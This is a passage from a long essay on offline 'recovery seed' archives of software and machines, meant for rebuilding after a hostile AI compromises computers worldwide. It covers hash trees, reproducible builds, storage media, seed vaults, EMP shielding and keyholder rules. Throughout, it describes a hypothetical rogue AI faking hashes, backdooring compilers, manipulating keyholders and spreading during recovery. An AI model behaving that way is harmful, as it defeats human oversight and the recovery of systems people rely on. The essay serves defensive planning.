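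Sharing spares saves money because members' equipment is unlikely to fail all at once. The transformer programme depends on the same assumption. A hostile AI could disable every member's machines on the same day, so a pool with one replacement for every 50 PCs would run out almost immediately. A shared reserve against a hostile AI should hold reusable seed machines and enough replacements to run every member's most important services at the same time.

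### Cost and obsolescence

Some utilities told GAO that they could not afford a spare even for a transformer that the whole grid relied on. A company would find it just as hard to justify spending $36 million on PCs that it hopes never to use. The seed costs only $80,000 for 100 workstations plus the accessories, and an organisation that can't afford 100 can start with four.

A company could also keep a larger stock by buying its normal replacements early. One that replaces 45,000 PCs every five years buys 9,000 a year. If it keeps each machine sealed for a year before giving it to an employee, it always has about 9,000 unused PCs, a fifth of its fleet. It would have to pay for one year's purchases a year early and for storage space, and each machine would lose a year of useful life. Some of those PCs might not predate an intrusion, so they would supplement an older seed stock rather than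 replace it.

The other objection is that stored computers become obsolete. CISA suggests replacing out-of-date hardware if it hinders system recovery, and a 2020 PC may not run an operating system from 2030. Custodians can avoid much of this problem by storing each set of software with machines of the same age and testing them together. A 2020 workstation that still works in ten years will run a 2020 compiler as well as it does now. It doesn't need to be fast, because it is only needed to get the next machines started.

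Old processors also have known flaws. Meltdown and Spectre, disclosed in January 2018, allow a malicious program to read other programs' data. To exploit them on a disconnected machine that runs only the archive's software, an attacker would first need to have planted a program in the archive. The risk grows once the machine joins a network, so people should use the old workstations to restore newer equipment and then put them back in storage.

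## Checking an archive without trusting the computers that check it

Suppose a technician hashes a compiler from an archive disc, and the result matches the hash in the archive's paper catalogue. The match shows that the copy is faithful if the computer is clean, but a compromised computer can display the expected hash regardless of what is on the disc. It can also hash a clean file correctly and then install an altered one. Running a second checking program on the same computer doesn't solve the problem, and a second computer might be compromised too.

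Checking an archive by hand would take too long. Hashing 64 bytes with SHA-256, a widely used hash function, takes most of a day with pencil and paper, so hashing one megabyte would take over 30 years.

The technician relies on both the reference hash in the catalogue and the computer that calculates the new one. Custodians can protect the reference by publishing it. To protect the calculation, they need several computers that an intruder is unlikely to have altered in the same way.

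People checking an archive can also make it harder for a compromised computer to fake a hash. They roll dice, put the resulting number in front of the file, and hash the two together on two unrelated computers. A compromised computer that has stored only the expected hash of the file will get the new one wrong, because calculating it requires the whole original file. But a computer reading a clean disc has the original file, so a correct hash doesn't show that it will install that file unaltered.

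### One hash for a whole archive

An archive may hold millions of files, which is too many hashes to publish. A *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, reduces them to one. With four files, A, B, C and D, it works like this:

1. Hash each file to get a, b, c and d.
2. Join a and b and hash the result to get e. Join c and d and hash the result to get f.
3. Join e and f and hash the result to get the *root*.

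If an intruder alters file C, c changes, which changes f and the root. Someone can check file C without the other three files if they have d, e and the published root. They hash C, join the result with d to calculate f, join e with f to calculate the root, and compare it with the published one.

Checking one file out of N takes about log₂ N extra hashes (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, 1992). That is about 20 hashes for a million files and 35 for the 27 billion at Software Heritage, whose identifiers work on a similar principle.

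The tree also helps custodians find where two copies of an archive differ. If the roots differ, custodians compare the two hashes below each root, follow the branch that doesn't match, and repeat until they reach the file that differs. Finding a single altered file among a million takes 20 steps.

### Printing the root in a newspaper

An intruder who can alter both the files and the catalogue can recalculate the whole tree. The archive will then be internally consistent, but its root will differ from the old one. Custodians should therefore publish the root where nobody can withdraw it. A SHA-256 root is 64 letters and digits, which fits in a small newspaper advertisement.

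People have printed roots in newspapers since the early 1990s. Stuart Haber developed the method with Scott Stornetta at the telephone research company Bellcore. In a message forwarded in May's *coming soon* (1994), Haber wrote that they had printed a root every week in the national Sunday edition of the New York Times for over two years. Their company, Surety, continued the notices. By 1999 it was receiving about 600,000 hashes a week from customers and reducing them to one, according to ESJ's *Protecting Data with a Digital Notary* (1999). In NYSSCPA's *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future*, Haber says that each printed number depends on every request since Surety's service started in 1995. Changing one old entry would therefore change every later notice.

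Libraries in many places keep newspapers on paper and microfilm, which an intruder can't alter over a network. Surety's *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof* points out that customers can check a record against a library copy without the company's help, but the legal blog Letters Blogatory notes that somebody has to go to the library. Custodians should look at the paper or microfilm, because a compromised computer could alter the online edition before displaying it. They should also check the notice on the day it appears, since an intruder could change the text before the newspaper prints it.

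A printed root also dates the archive, because the files must have existed when the newspaper went to press. A notice from 2025 is therefore good evidence that nobody added anything to the archive in 2026, but it is no evidence that the files were clean in 2025.

### Timestamps and public logs

Surety's customers had to wait up to a week for the next notice. A *trusted timestamp* is quicker. The customer sends a hash to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time and signs the result. But anyone who steals the service's secret key can issue timestamps with any date.

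A public *append-only log* is a hash tree that its operator can add to but can't quietly rewrite. Anyone who has saved an old root can ask the operator for a short proof that the current log still contains everything the old one did. Web browsers use such logs to help expose fraudulent website certificates, and the Go programming language keeps one of the hashes of its published packages. If every release has to appear in the log, an intruder can't send one victim a special version without leaving a record that others can find.

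The operator could still show different logs to different people, who would notice only if they compared roots. Logs are also online, so people might not be able to reach or trust them after a worldwide compromise. Logs are most useful before a compromise, when custodians are deciding what to archive and can save the log's current root and print it with their archive's root.

### What signatures add, and what a stolen key takes away

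A hash on paper can only identify files that existed when somebody wrote it down, but digital signatures let custodians check later files too. With a printed copy of the Debian project's public key, they can check a security fix that Debian releases next year, provided that nobody has stolen the matching secret key.

Someone who steals a signing key can sign an altered program and give the signature an old date, because the signer chooses the date. Nobody can then tell genuine old signatures from forged ones. To avoid this, Bayer and colleagues suggest timestamping the file and its signature together while the key is still safe. If the timestamp proves that a signature existed in 2024, someone who stole the key in 2026 can't have made it. Custodians can get the same protection by including every signature in the hash tree whose root they print. They still have to judge when the theft happened,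 which may be as hard as finding the date of the first hostile change.

### If someone breaks the hash function

All these methods assume that nobody can produce a *collision*, which is a pair of different files with the same hash. That assumption is false for SHA-1, the function behind version 1 of Software Heritage's identifiers (SWHIDs). Leurent and Peyrin's *SHA-1 is a Shambles* dates the function's design to 1995 and the first theoretical attack on it to 2004. In 2017, *The First Collision for Full SHA-1* presented two different PDF documents with the same hash.

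Leurent and Peyrin then carried out a more powerful attack, in which the attacker chooses different beginnings for two files and calculates endings that make their hashes match. It took two months on 900 graphics cards, and they estimated renting the computing power would cost about $45,000. A hostile AI with access to a data centre could easily afford that.

To exploit a SHA-1 collision, an intruder has to create both files, because nobody has published a practical way to match the hash of a file that somebody else wrote. The danger is that a contributor like Jia Tan, who planted the xz backdoor, could write a harmless file and a hostile one with the same hash, then submit the harmless one. Reviewers would approve it, custodians would print its identifier, and that identifier would later match the hostile file too.

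In *Version 2 of SWHID, ISO/IEC 18670:2025?*, the developer kpcyrd (2026) questioned why the SWHID standard, adopted in 2025, relied on SHA-1. Dellaiera (2026) replied in the same discussion that SWHIDs use SHA-1 to identify source code, not for security. He added that the hash covers each object's type and length, which makes known attacks harder to apply. Zacchiroli, who co-wrote the specification, pointed out that SWHIDs use a version of SHA-1 that detects collisions. According to SWHID's published answers, files made with currently known attacks don't get valid identifiers, and the format leaves room for a version 2 with a different hash function.

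Dellaiera's distinction is reasonable for citing a program in a research paper. But a custodian who prints a SWHID to check a disc years later is relying on it for security, and the collision detector only covers known attacks. Git signatures have a similar weakness. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) explains that signing a Git commit means signing a SHA-1 hash, and that the Bitcoin Core project therefore adds a SHA-512 hash of the files to each signed commit.

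Custodians should record at least two hashes of each file, using functions with different designs, such as SHA-256 and SHA-3. An intruder would then need a single pair of files that collides under both functions. Surety also used two functions in 1999, which produced 128-bit and 160-bit hashes. These were probably MD5 and SHA-1, and researchers have since produced collisions for each, so using two functions doesn't guarantee permanent protection.

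Bayer and colleagues worked out how to renew a timestamp before its hash function fails. The new timestamp has to cover the file as well as the old certificate. Haber and Stornetta had mistakenly covered only the certificate in an earlier paper. For an archive, renewal means reading every file again, hashing it with a stronger function and printing a new root while the old one is still reliable. This depends on having warning that the old function is weakening, and a hostile AI that found a way to break SHA-256 would have no reason to publish it, which is a good argument for using two functions from the start.

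Lists of known-bad software have a different problem. *Git Hash Chain Malleability* (Ginesin, 2026) shows that an attacker can take a signed Git commit and, without the key, make a second one with the same files and a valid signature but a different hash. This can't hide a change to the files, but a list that identifies a backdoored commit by its original hash would miss the second one. Such lists should therefore record hashes of the files themselves.

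### Reproducible builds

Hashes can show that a binary hasn't changed, but not that it came from the published source code. The SolarWinds intruders exploited this by swapping a source file during the build. A build is *reproducible* if anyone using the same source code, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. Independent groups can then compile the program and compare hashes, so an intruder has to compromise all of them to avoid detection.

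Most programs don't build this way by default. According to *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), the most common reason is that the build puts the current time into the binary, and the second most common is that it puts in the name of the folder it ran in. Programmers have to remove these differences one by one.

Levsen runs a service that rebuilds the packages Debian distributes, using Debian's records of how it originally built them. The table gives the share that came out identical in May 2026.

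| Debian packages | For ordinary PC processors | The same for all processors |
|---|---|---|
| Next release (forky) | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| Debian 13 (trixie) | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Security updates for Debian 13 | 82.7% | 82.9% |

The result in the last row is based on few packages, but it is unfortunate because custodians who keep an old release would want to check its security updates very carefully. Another, stricter set of tests deliberately varies the build conditions. In June 2026, Reproducible Builds, the project that coordinates this work, listed 95.4% of the next release's packages for PC processors as passing. Another 3.3% differed between builds, and most of the rest failed to build.

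The share should rise further. In Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026), Paul Gevers announced that Debian had begun to block new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible. Levsen adds that the team can still grant exceptions.

These percentages offer little protection if only one group does the rebuilding. Levsen counts five or six rebuilding services for Debian and asks for more, so that people don't have to trust him alone. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) finds very few independent verifiers for software in general. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) reports that F-Droid, which distributes Android apps, still runs its own verification server, so an intruder there might be able to alter both the apps and the checks. The June report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a more promising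 demonstration, in which a Debian computer refuses to install a package unless enough independent rebuilders have confirmed it.

Custodians must also be able to repeat a build years later. The F-Droid researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had once been reproducible. According to Reproducible Builds' July report, 83% still built and 94% of those were identical, or about 78% of the total. Missing dependencies caused about three quarters of the failed builds. An archive should therefore hold the exact compiler and every package that a build needs. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) adds that people must be able to work out from the published binary which source code and build environment produced it.

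A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean tampering. The July report also covers a study of 12,180 popular PyPI releases, in which one automated tool reproduced the published files exactly only 15.4% of the time and another only 19.1%. If four out of five rebuilds fail to match for innocent reasons, a real implant is easy to overlook.

A match does not rule out every implant either. A backdoor in the source code will appear in every rebuild, and so will one inserted by a tampered compiler if all the rebuilders use that compiler. The programmer David A. Wheeler developed a test for the second problem. The tester compiles the source code of compiler X with an unrelated compiler, Y. This produces a working copy of X, although its machine code differs from the distributed version because Y translates differently. The tester then uses that copy to compile the source code of X again. If the distributed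 X is clean and the build is reproducible, the result should match it exactly. A tampered X escapes detection only if Y has been altered to help it. A compiler from a much older disc, running on an equally old machine, would be a very good choice for Y.

### Wittkotter's discs for machines not yet built

Erland Wittkotter has proposed a way to develop software when every available computer may be compromised. He assumes that a hacking AI is already on programmers' machines and can add hidden features while they compile their code. Since they can't detect this at the time, he suggests they write the compiled program and its hashes to a medium that nobody can alter, such as a CD, and inspect them later, possibly with machines that haven't been built yet.

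The inspection machines would be as simple as possible so that experts could study the whole design. Each would run one program at a time, keep its instructions in a separate part of memory from the data it examines, and have no network connection. If a machine found a hidden feature on an old disc, people could use the log of every tool used on the program to trace the tampering.

The proposal suits an offline archive because custodians can start now with ordinary discs. But if the AI alters the program before the computer hashes it, the disc will hold an altered program with a matching hash. Wittkotter accepts that attackers could fool people at this stage. The AI could also write a clean program to the disc and install an altered one elsewhere, which would give the custodians a clean copy but hide the attack from later inspectors.

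His assumption that programmers know their source code well enough to notice hostile changes seems too optimistic. On a compromised machine, the screen may not show what is in the file. Even on clean machines, programmers overlooked Jia Tan's typing error in xz.

The inspection machines are more plausible, at least for simple tasks. Hobbyists have photographed the 6502, a processor from 1975 with about 3,500 transistors, and mapped its circuits, so people can check a chip of that size against its design. A processor that hashes one megabyte a second would take about five and a half hours to hash a 20-gigabyte golden image, which is slow but usable. Wittkotter also wants the machines to confirm that a compiled program does only what its source code describes. No method can do this for every program. Rebuilding the program and comparing the two binaries is more realistic, but a modern compiler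 may need far more memory than such a simple machine has.

### Five custodians and one shared flaw

Suppose five custodians, each with a copy of the same archive, calculate its root on their own computers. If each computer has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that all five are compromised is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Now add a 5% chance that the computers share a flaw that lets an intruder into all of them. The chance that all five are compromised rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00001, or about 5%, which is 5,000 times higher. Halving the chance of a shared flaw would halve this risk, which would barely change if the archive had twice as many custodians.

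The 5% figure is only an illustration. After a worldwide compromise, the chance that five modern, connected computers share a flaw might be far higher.

The custodians also shouldn't settle a disagreement by majority vote. Even without a shared flaw, there is about a 0.9% chance that at least three of the five computers are compromised, and three could outvote the two honest ones. It is safer to stop and investigate any disagreement. The custodians should expect to do this fairly often, since the chance that at least one of the five is compromised is 41%. They can use the printed root to find which result is right and the hash tree to find which files differ.

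To be independent, the custodians need computers with processors and firmware from different makers, and preferably at least one computer that predates the period under suspicion. They also need different operating systems, and hashing programs written by different people. A competent programmer can implement SHA-256 in an afternoon. The custodians shouldn't share an employer or an administrator, and they should live in different countries so that one government can't order all of them to accept a false result. They also shouldn't all use the same AI model to write or check their programs, because it could introduce or miss the same flaw in every one.

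People checking the archive also need a way to compare results without using a suspect network. A root hash is short enough to read aloud at a meeting or send on a postcard.

### Testing whether the discs still read

Discs and tapes can also fail without anyone tampering with them. The simplest test is to read every file once a year, calculate its hashes and compare them with the printed catalogue. A recovery seed is small enough to check this way.

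Custodians of a larger archive can test a random sample. If 10 of 1,000 discs have become unreadable, reading 100 discs gives about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them, and reading 300 gives about 97%. Custodians should choose the discs by rolling dice, because a compromised computer could avoid choosing the altered ones.

Decay and tampering usually look different. A decaying disc tends to produce read errors, and many drives can report how many errors they corrected, which gives some warning before data is lost. A disc that reads without errors but gives the wrong hash is more suspicious. The cause may still be faulty memory in the computer, so the custodians should try the disc on an unrelated machine before concluding that somebody has replaced it.

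When a disc starts to fail, the archive's keepers should copy it early and check the new disc on a different computer from the one that wrote it. They should keep the old disc even if parts of it are unreadable, because they can still use the surviving files to check the new copy.

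## Physical protection and custody

The custodians of a recovery seed have to protect it from fire and the other hazards that threaten any archive, and from an intruder who wants to find it, swap its contents or persuade someone to open it.

### What a store has to withstand

An ordinary fire safe is unsuitable for discs. In the American rating system, a safe for documents keeps its contents below about 177 °C, which paper survives. The polycarbonate in a disc softens at about 147 °C, so discs in such a safe might warp during a fire. Safes for magnetic tape keep their contents below about 66 °C, and a stricter class keeps them below 52 °C.

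Fires often lead to water damage from firefighters' hoses, so custodians can keep the copies in sealed bags, off the floor and out of basements. They should also choose a room that stays cool without power, since a shutdown to contain the AI might cut the electricity for weeks.

A thief could replace an archived copy with a convincing fake, although stealing public software reveals no secrets. War can make an archive inaccessible even if the building is undamaged. Neglect is probably the most likely hazard, because skipping a yearly test has no visible effect, and after a few changes of staff nobody may remember who has the key.

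### Tape, disks, flash, optical discs and glass

Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026) reports that magnetic tapes and hard disks degrade after "a few years or decades." The range is wide because their lifetime depends heavily on how people store them. In the table, the lifetimes for tape and Blu-ray are manufacturers' claims, and the prices are approximate and change quickly.

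| Medium | Lifetime in storage | Capacity of one unit | Cost | Needed to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTO tape, ninth generation | 30 years in a cool, dry room | 18 TB | About $100 a cartridge, several thousand dollars for a drive | A drive of a compatible generation |
| Hard disk | No guaranteed shelf life; 5 to 10 years is a cautious plan | Up to 30 TB or more | A few hundred dollars | Almost any PC |
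| Flash (SSDs and USB sticks) | At least a year at 30 °C for a worn PC drive, longer for a new one | Up to several TB | More per terabyte than hard disks | Almost any PC |
| Recordable Blu-ray disc | 50 years or more, depending on the brand | 25 to 128 GB | A few dollars to $20 a disc, about $100 for a drive | A Blu-ray drive |
| Glass | Over 10,000 years, from accelerated ageing | 2 or 4.8 TB | Not on sale | A special microscope and decoding software |

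The glass figures come from Project Silica at Microsoft. Its laser fires extremely short pulses that leave tiny marks in hundreds of layers inside a glass plate, and a microscope reads them. *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage*, published in Nature in February 2026, reports 4.8 terabytes in a plate 120 mm square and 2 mm thick. One laser beam writes 25.6 megabits a second, so it would need more than 17 days to fill the plate, or about 35 hours to write the 403 gigabytes of Debian 13 packages.

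The team also wrote data in borosilicate, the cheap glass used in oven doors and cookware. Black (2026) reports in *Project Silica* that a borosilicate plate holds only 2 terabytes, but that the machines that write and read it are simpler. The 10,000-year figure comes from this glass. As with piqlFilm, researchers calculated it from accelerated tests. Microsoft's *Project Silica's advances in glass storage technology* adds that glass resists water, heat and dust.

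Custodians can't buy any of this yet. Black, the project's research director, reports that the research finished in 2025 and that the laser is the only remaining obstacle to a product. The reading device relies on machine learning to decode the microscope's images. This is a drawback in an archive meant for use against a hostile AI, because nobody can inspect a trained model the way an expert can read the source code of Piql's decoder. People would have to check the decoded files against the archive's printed hashes.

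A recovery seed needs a medium that an intruder can't rewrite and that people can still find a machine to read, but it doesn't need to last 10,000 years. Write-once Blu-ray discs meet both requirements well for now. Five 100-gigabyte discs would hold the Debian packages, and drives are cheap enough to store several. But Sony stopped making recordable Blu-ray discs in February 2025, so it would be sensible to buy discs and drives soon. Tape is better for collections of many terabytes. A second copy on a different medium protects against a manufacturing fault that ruins every disc in a batch.

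### The Svalbard Global Seed Vault

The best-known reserve of this general kind is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, on the same Arctic island as GitHub's archival film. It keeps duplicate seeds for the world's gene banks, which store many crop varieties for breeders and researchers. One of these gene banks has had to rebuild its collection from the vault.

The International Centre for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) ran a gene bank in Aleppo, Syria. Between 2008 and 2014 it sent 116,476 distinct seed samples to the Svalbard seed vault. ICARDA puts this at 80% of the collection it held in Syria, while the Crop Trust, which helps run the vault, puts it at 83% and says another 13,939 samples went to Turkey. By 2015 the war had made it impossible to run the gene bank. According to ICARDA, the seeds in Aleppo were still safely stored, but staff could no longer grow fresh ones from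 them or send any out. After a cyberattack, a country might similarly have intact data centres that nobody is willing to switch on.

ICARDA withdrew 38,073 accessions from the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in 2015 and 54,354 in 2017, according to the vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco* (2017). It withdrew the remaining 24,049 in 2019. Staff at new sites in Lebanon and Morocco sowed the first batch within two months and harvested new seed the next year. By August 2019, they had put fresh seed of 42,729 accessions back in the vault, according to the vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* (2019). Crop Trust's *More Than 50,000 Seeds Withdrawn From Seed Vault* (2017) puts its contributions to the shipping up to then at just over $75,000.

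The withdrawals are good evidence that an institution can lose the use of its main site and rebuild from a distant duplicate, if it made the duplicate in time. They are much weaker evidence about software, because nobody was trying to alter the seeds, and the planes and phones worked normally. A seed also passes its most important test when it germinates, whereas a compiler with a backdoor runs just like a clean one. One clear advantage of software is that custodians can copy a disc in an hour and never let the original leave the building.

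Water has also been a problem at the vault, entering the outer part of the access tunnel after heavy rain in October 2016. A joint statement published by the Crop Trust (2017) attributes the leak to permafrost that had not formed as planners projected. The Norwegian government reported that no seeds were harmed and that pumps were running around the clock to remove any water. Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Towards a watertight access tunnel* describes the first repairs, which included digging drainage ditches and removing equipment that had been warming the tunnel. In *The government proposes to allocate 100 million NOK*, the Norwegian government proposed spending about $12.7 million on a concrete tunnel and a separate building for the refrigeration and emergency power. High North News' *Svalbard Seed Vault Reparations Nearly Complete* quotes the state's building agency as expecting to spend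 a fifth more.

Within nine years, a site chosen for its natural cold needed electric pumps at its entrance. Custodians of a software archive should ask what would happen to it if the power went off and nobody could visit for a year.

The seed vault's ownership rule is worth copying. Depositors keep legal ownership of their seeds, and the vault can't distribute them, according to News Ghana's *Arctic Seed Vault Hits 1.3 Million Samples in Historic 2026 Deposit* (2026). Ukraine still relies on the vault during wartime. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine transfers samples from national seed collection to Global Seed Vault* (2026) reports that the country sent 773 samples, its first deposit since the full-scale Russian invasion.

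### Estonia's data embassy

A copy kept abroad is safer from war at home, but the host country's police could search the building, or its courts could order the contents seized. Estonia addressed this problem with a treaty when it set up a *data embassy*, a room of servers in Luxembourg. e-Estonia (2020) describes ten datasets that the government regularly backs up there, including the treasury's information system and the population, land and business registers.

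The Vienna Convention protects ordinary embassies, but it was unclear whether it covered a rack of servers. Estonia did not want to be the first country to test this in court, so it negotiated a separate agreement with Luxembourg, according to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*. Under the agreement, signed in June 2017, Luxembourg leases working premises to Estonia and must give Estonia's authorised representative access. Luxembourg officials, including the police and the military, may not enter or read the data without Estonia's approval, according to Euronews (2019). Monaco opened a similar e-embassy in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

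An archive could use the same legal model, but the treaty restrains Luxembourg's officials and would not stop an intruder. Estonia keeps the servers holding its copies up to date, presumably over a network, so a hostile AI with the right credentials might reach them. Write-once discs in a cupboard in the same room would have the same legal protection, and a hostile AI could not reach them over a network.

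The agreement also defines *force majeure* as an unforeseeable event beyond the parties' control that prevents them from meeting their obligations. A worldwide compromise could fit that definition, so a host might argue that it was excused from providing access. A treaty for a recovery seed should state that the owner can collect its discs in those circumstances.

### Electromagnetic pulse

People fighting a hostile AI might themselves destroy electronics. A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an *electromagnetic pulse*, a burst of radiation that induces high voltages in wires. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for RAND, examines whether the United States could use such pulses to cripple an AI that had spread around the world.

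He focuses on the fast first part of the pulse, called E1, whose field can reach 50,000 volts per metre. That would put 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. Longer wires pick up more energy. A slower part of the pulse, E3, could do catastrophic damage to the power grid.

Vermeer doubts that the plan would work. Only about 100,000 square kilometres under each explosion, roughly the area of South Korea, would get more than 75% of the peak field. By his estimate, covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. He lists four conditions for using the pulse:

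- It would have to damage enough electronics, although many buildings would shield the machines inside them.
- The United States would need enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them.
- The attack would have to harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to survive and keep fighting.
- Other nuclear powers would have to refrain from striking back at what looked like a nuclear attack.

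Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold, and suggests that cutting the power to a data centre or region would probably be better where people can identify the target. A shielded archive would make the third condition slightly more likely to hold, because people would have something left to rebuild with. But he points out that the AI might also have shielded robots or backups.

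Most of an archive's contents should survive an electromagnetic pulse. Paper, film, glass and optical discs have no circuits to damage. Tape is magnetic, but a pulse of 50,000 volts per metre has a magnetic field of only about 0.17 millitesla. That is roughly three times the Earth's own field and more than a thousand times too weak to erase a modern cartridge, though the small chip inside each cartridge might fail. The computers, drives and chip programmers are at much greater risk, and without them people can't read the digital media.

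Engineers measure shielding in decibels, and every 20 decibels cuts the field by a factor of ten. Vermeer gives 20 decibels for a windowless building with metal siding, which would leave 5,000 volts per metre inside. The US military's standard for critical ground facilities requires about 80 decibels across a wide range of frequencies, which would leave 5 volts per metre. Reaching that level takes a continuous metal enclosure with conductive seals around the door and a filter on every cable that passes through the wall.

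A small reserve can get much of the benefit of shielding against an electromagnetic pulse more cheaply, because stored machines don't need power or a network. Custodians can remove every cable, wrap each machine in cardboard and put it in a steel container with conductive tape over the seams. They can't be sure how well a homemade container works without testing it across many frequencies. Keeping sets of machines in regions thousands of kilometres apart adds protection, since one explosion is unlikely to expose them all to a strong field.

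### Choosing the sites and the keyholders

Custodians have to decide whether to keep the sites secret. The Seed Vault's location is public, while GovInsider reported that the location of Estonia's servers would "remain secret". Secrecy makes an attack harder to plan, but a hostile AI might work out a site from invoices, phone records or delivery routes. Secrecy also makes neglect harder to notice. When water got into the Seed Vault's tunnel, worldwide press coverage gave its partners good reason to reassure depositors and pay for repairs. A secret archive is also lost if everyone who knows its location dies. A reasonable compromise is to publish the archive's existence, its hashes and most of its sites, and keep one or two extra copies in places that few people know about.

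More sites are almost always better for public software. If an intruder has an independent 10% chance of destroying the copy at each of three sites, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%. For confidential records, each extra site increases the risk of exposure. If the intruder has the same independent 10% chance of reading each copy, the chance that they read at least one of the three is 27%. Custodians could therefore keep compilers at many sites and patient records at only a few. Extra sites also take staff time. With five sites, a new copy every three months and a rule that people always visit in pairs, the custodians would make 40 individual trips a year.

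Visiting in pairs is an example of *two-person access*, which armed forces use for nuclear weapons. Both people must be present, and each must understand the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Ideally, neither can open the store alone. The custodians can ensure this by splitting the lock's combination. If the combination is 472915, for example, they can give one keyholder a random number, 618204, and the other 854711. Adding the two and dropping the leading 1 gives the combination, but neither number alone reveals anything about it.

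That arrangement fails if one keyholder dies. Secret-sharing schemes avoid this by letting any two of three people, or any three of five, recover the combination. In the two-of-three version, the secret is the number at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each keyholder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the secret, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real schemes do the same with whole numbers that wrap around, so that a single point reveals nothing about the secret.

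For illustration, the table uses a 10% chance that an AI persuades any given keyholder to open the store when they shouldn't, and a 20% chance that any given keyholder is unreachable in an emergency.

| Keyholders needed | Chance the AI persuades enough of them | Chance enough are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 10% | 80% |
| Both of two | 1% | 64% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 90% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 94% |

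Requiring three of five keyholders does better than requiring both of two in each column, although more people must stay trained and willing. The figures hold only if the keyholders are independent, and one forged order from a president could deceive all five at once.

Custodians can also ensure that no single group knows both where a copy is and how to open it. The data embassy divides control in a similar way. Luxembourg's government owns the data centre, according to the OECD, while an Estonian agency is responsible for the embassy's security. For a recovery seed, one group might look after a sealed safe without knowing its combination, while another holds shares of the combination without knowing the safe's address. An intruder would have to win over people in both groups. However, this arrangement would slow recovery in an emergency, because the two groups would have to find each other,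 perhaps without working phones.

### Whether physical barriers hold against persuasion

The custody rules matter most if the AI is good at manipulating people. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that defenders can still make an attack by such an AI unreliable. In their example, two people exchange a message that an AI is trying to intercept. As the AI becomes more capable, they move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals and finally encrypt with a *one-time pad*, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. If the key stays secret, the AI can't break the encryption however intelligent it is, because every possible message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well.

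The AI could instead try to persuade Alice or Bob. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is "not assured" and that each attempt risks exposing the AI. If several people must agree, it has to persuade each of them. Vermeer and Heitzenrater claim only that these defences would take the AI time and effort to overcome and would give people a chance to notice it. They call this a hypothesis that still needs testing.

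A forum commentary on their work points out that Stuxnet has already crossed an air gap, and argues that people can be manipulated into defeating shielding and encryption as well. If human-level attackers have beaten these measures, it would be rash to expect the same measures to stop a superintelligence. The commentary also cites the *AI box* experiments, in which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI and often talked volunteers into releasing him, though some held out. It describes the proposal for several people in a chain as more promising, but questions whether the remaining risk would be as tiny as RAND suggests.

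These examples are weaker evidence against the security of a sealed archive than against that of a working facility. Stuxnet relied on people carrying files into the plant, but nobody needs to carry files into a cupboard of finished discs. The volunteers in the AI box experiments had agreed to talk to the "AI", whereas custodians can refuse to discuss the archive with anyone they haven't met in person. Among open-source maintainers, the maintainer of xz gave in to pressure, while the one whom AISI's test agents pressed refused.

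The archive is most exposed when people add new copies or open it in an emergency, so the rules should cover those occasions in detail. Custodians could agree in advance that:

- no phone call, email or video is a sufficient reason to open the store, whoever appears to be speaking;
- a request must come in person, from people the keyholders already know, with a code from a sealed paper list;
- the keyholders wait 48 hours and tell the other sites before they open anything;
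- they open one site at a time, copy the discs there and leave the originals behind.

The waiting period is harmful if hospitals are without computers, so custodians might waive it for a separate emergency set whose loss they could accept. They can test the other rules by occasionally sending a false request and seeing who complies.

No rule helps much against soldiers with a court order or against threats to a keyholder's family. Putting the keyholders in different countries makes it harder to coerce enough of them, and keeping their names private makes them harder to find. An AI could also hire people to befriend a keyholder over several years. Replacing one keyholder every year or two would limit how long these friendships stayed useful, but each replacement also gives the AI a chance to get its own candidate appointed.

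An attacker can also exploit strict access rules to keep the archive shut. If three of five keyholders must agree to open it, an AI could block a genuine rebuild by persuading three of them that every request is a trick. The written rules should state when keyholders must open the archive as well as when they must refuse. Keeping copies of public software elsewhere, under different keyholders, would give people another source if one group refused.

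## Restoring from the archive while the AI is still active

Once the keyholders agree to open the archive, people may have to rebuild while the AI is still running on machines they haven't found. Perry and colleagues describe how this can go wrong with a human attacker. Investigators know of six compromised machines but not how the attacker got in, and the recovery team takes all six offline to rebuild them. The attacker notices this from a seventh machine and may then destroy everything else within reach.

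Security teams usually try to understand the whole break-in before they remove an intruder, though they may act sooner if the intruder is stealing or destroying things. Waiting is riskier with a hostile AI, which could use the time to copy itself. The archive makes the choice between waiting and acting a little easier. Its machines have never been online, so a team can prepare clean replacements in a closed room without alerting the AI.

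The team also has to hide its plans. Perry and colleagues point out that an attacker may be reading the team's email, calendars and chat, and suggest using cheap new laptops and a separate messaging system. After a worldwide compromise, even new laptops might not be safe, so it would be better for the team to meet in person and write on paper.

### Starting the first clean machine

Suppose a team is restoring a hospital's records after a worldwide compromise. The team first confirms that the room is isolated by having someone who didn't set it up search for network cables, phones and anything else with a radio. One phone in a coat pocket could give the AI a connection. So could an old PC that a new colleague puts back into use by mistake, which is why Perry and colleagues suggest putting conspicuous stickers on compromised machines and watching the network for their hardware addresses.

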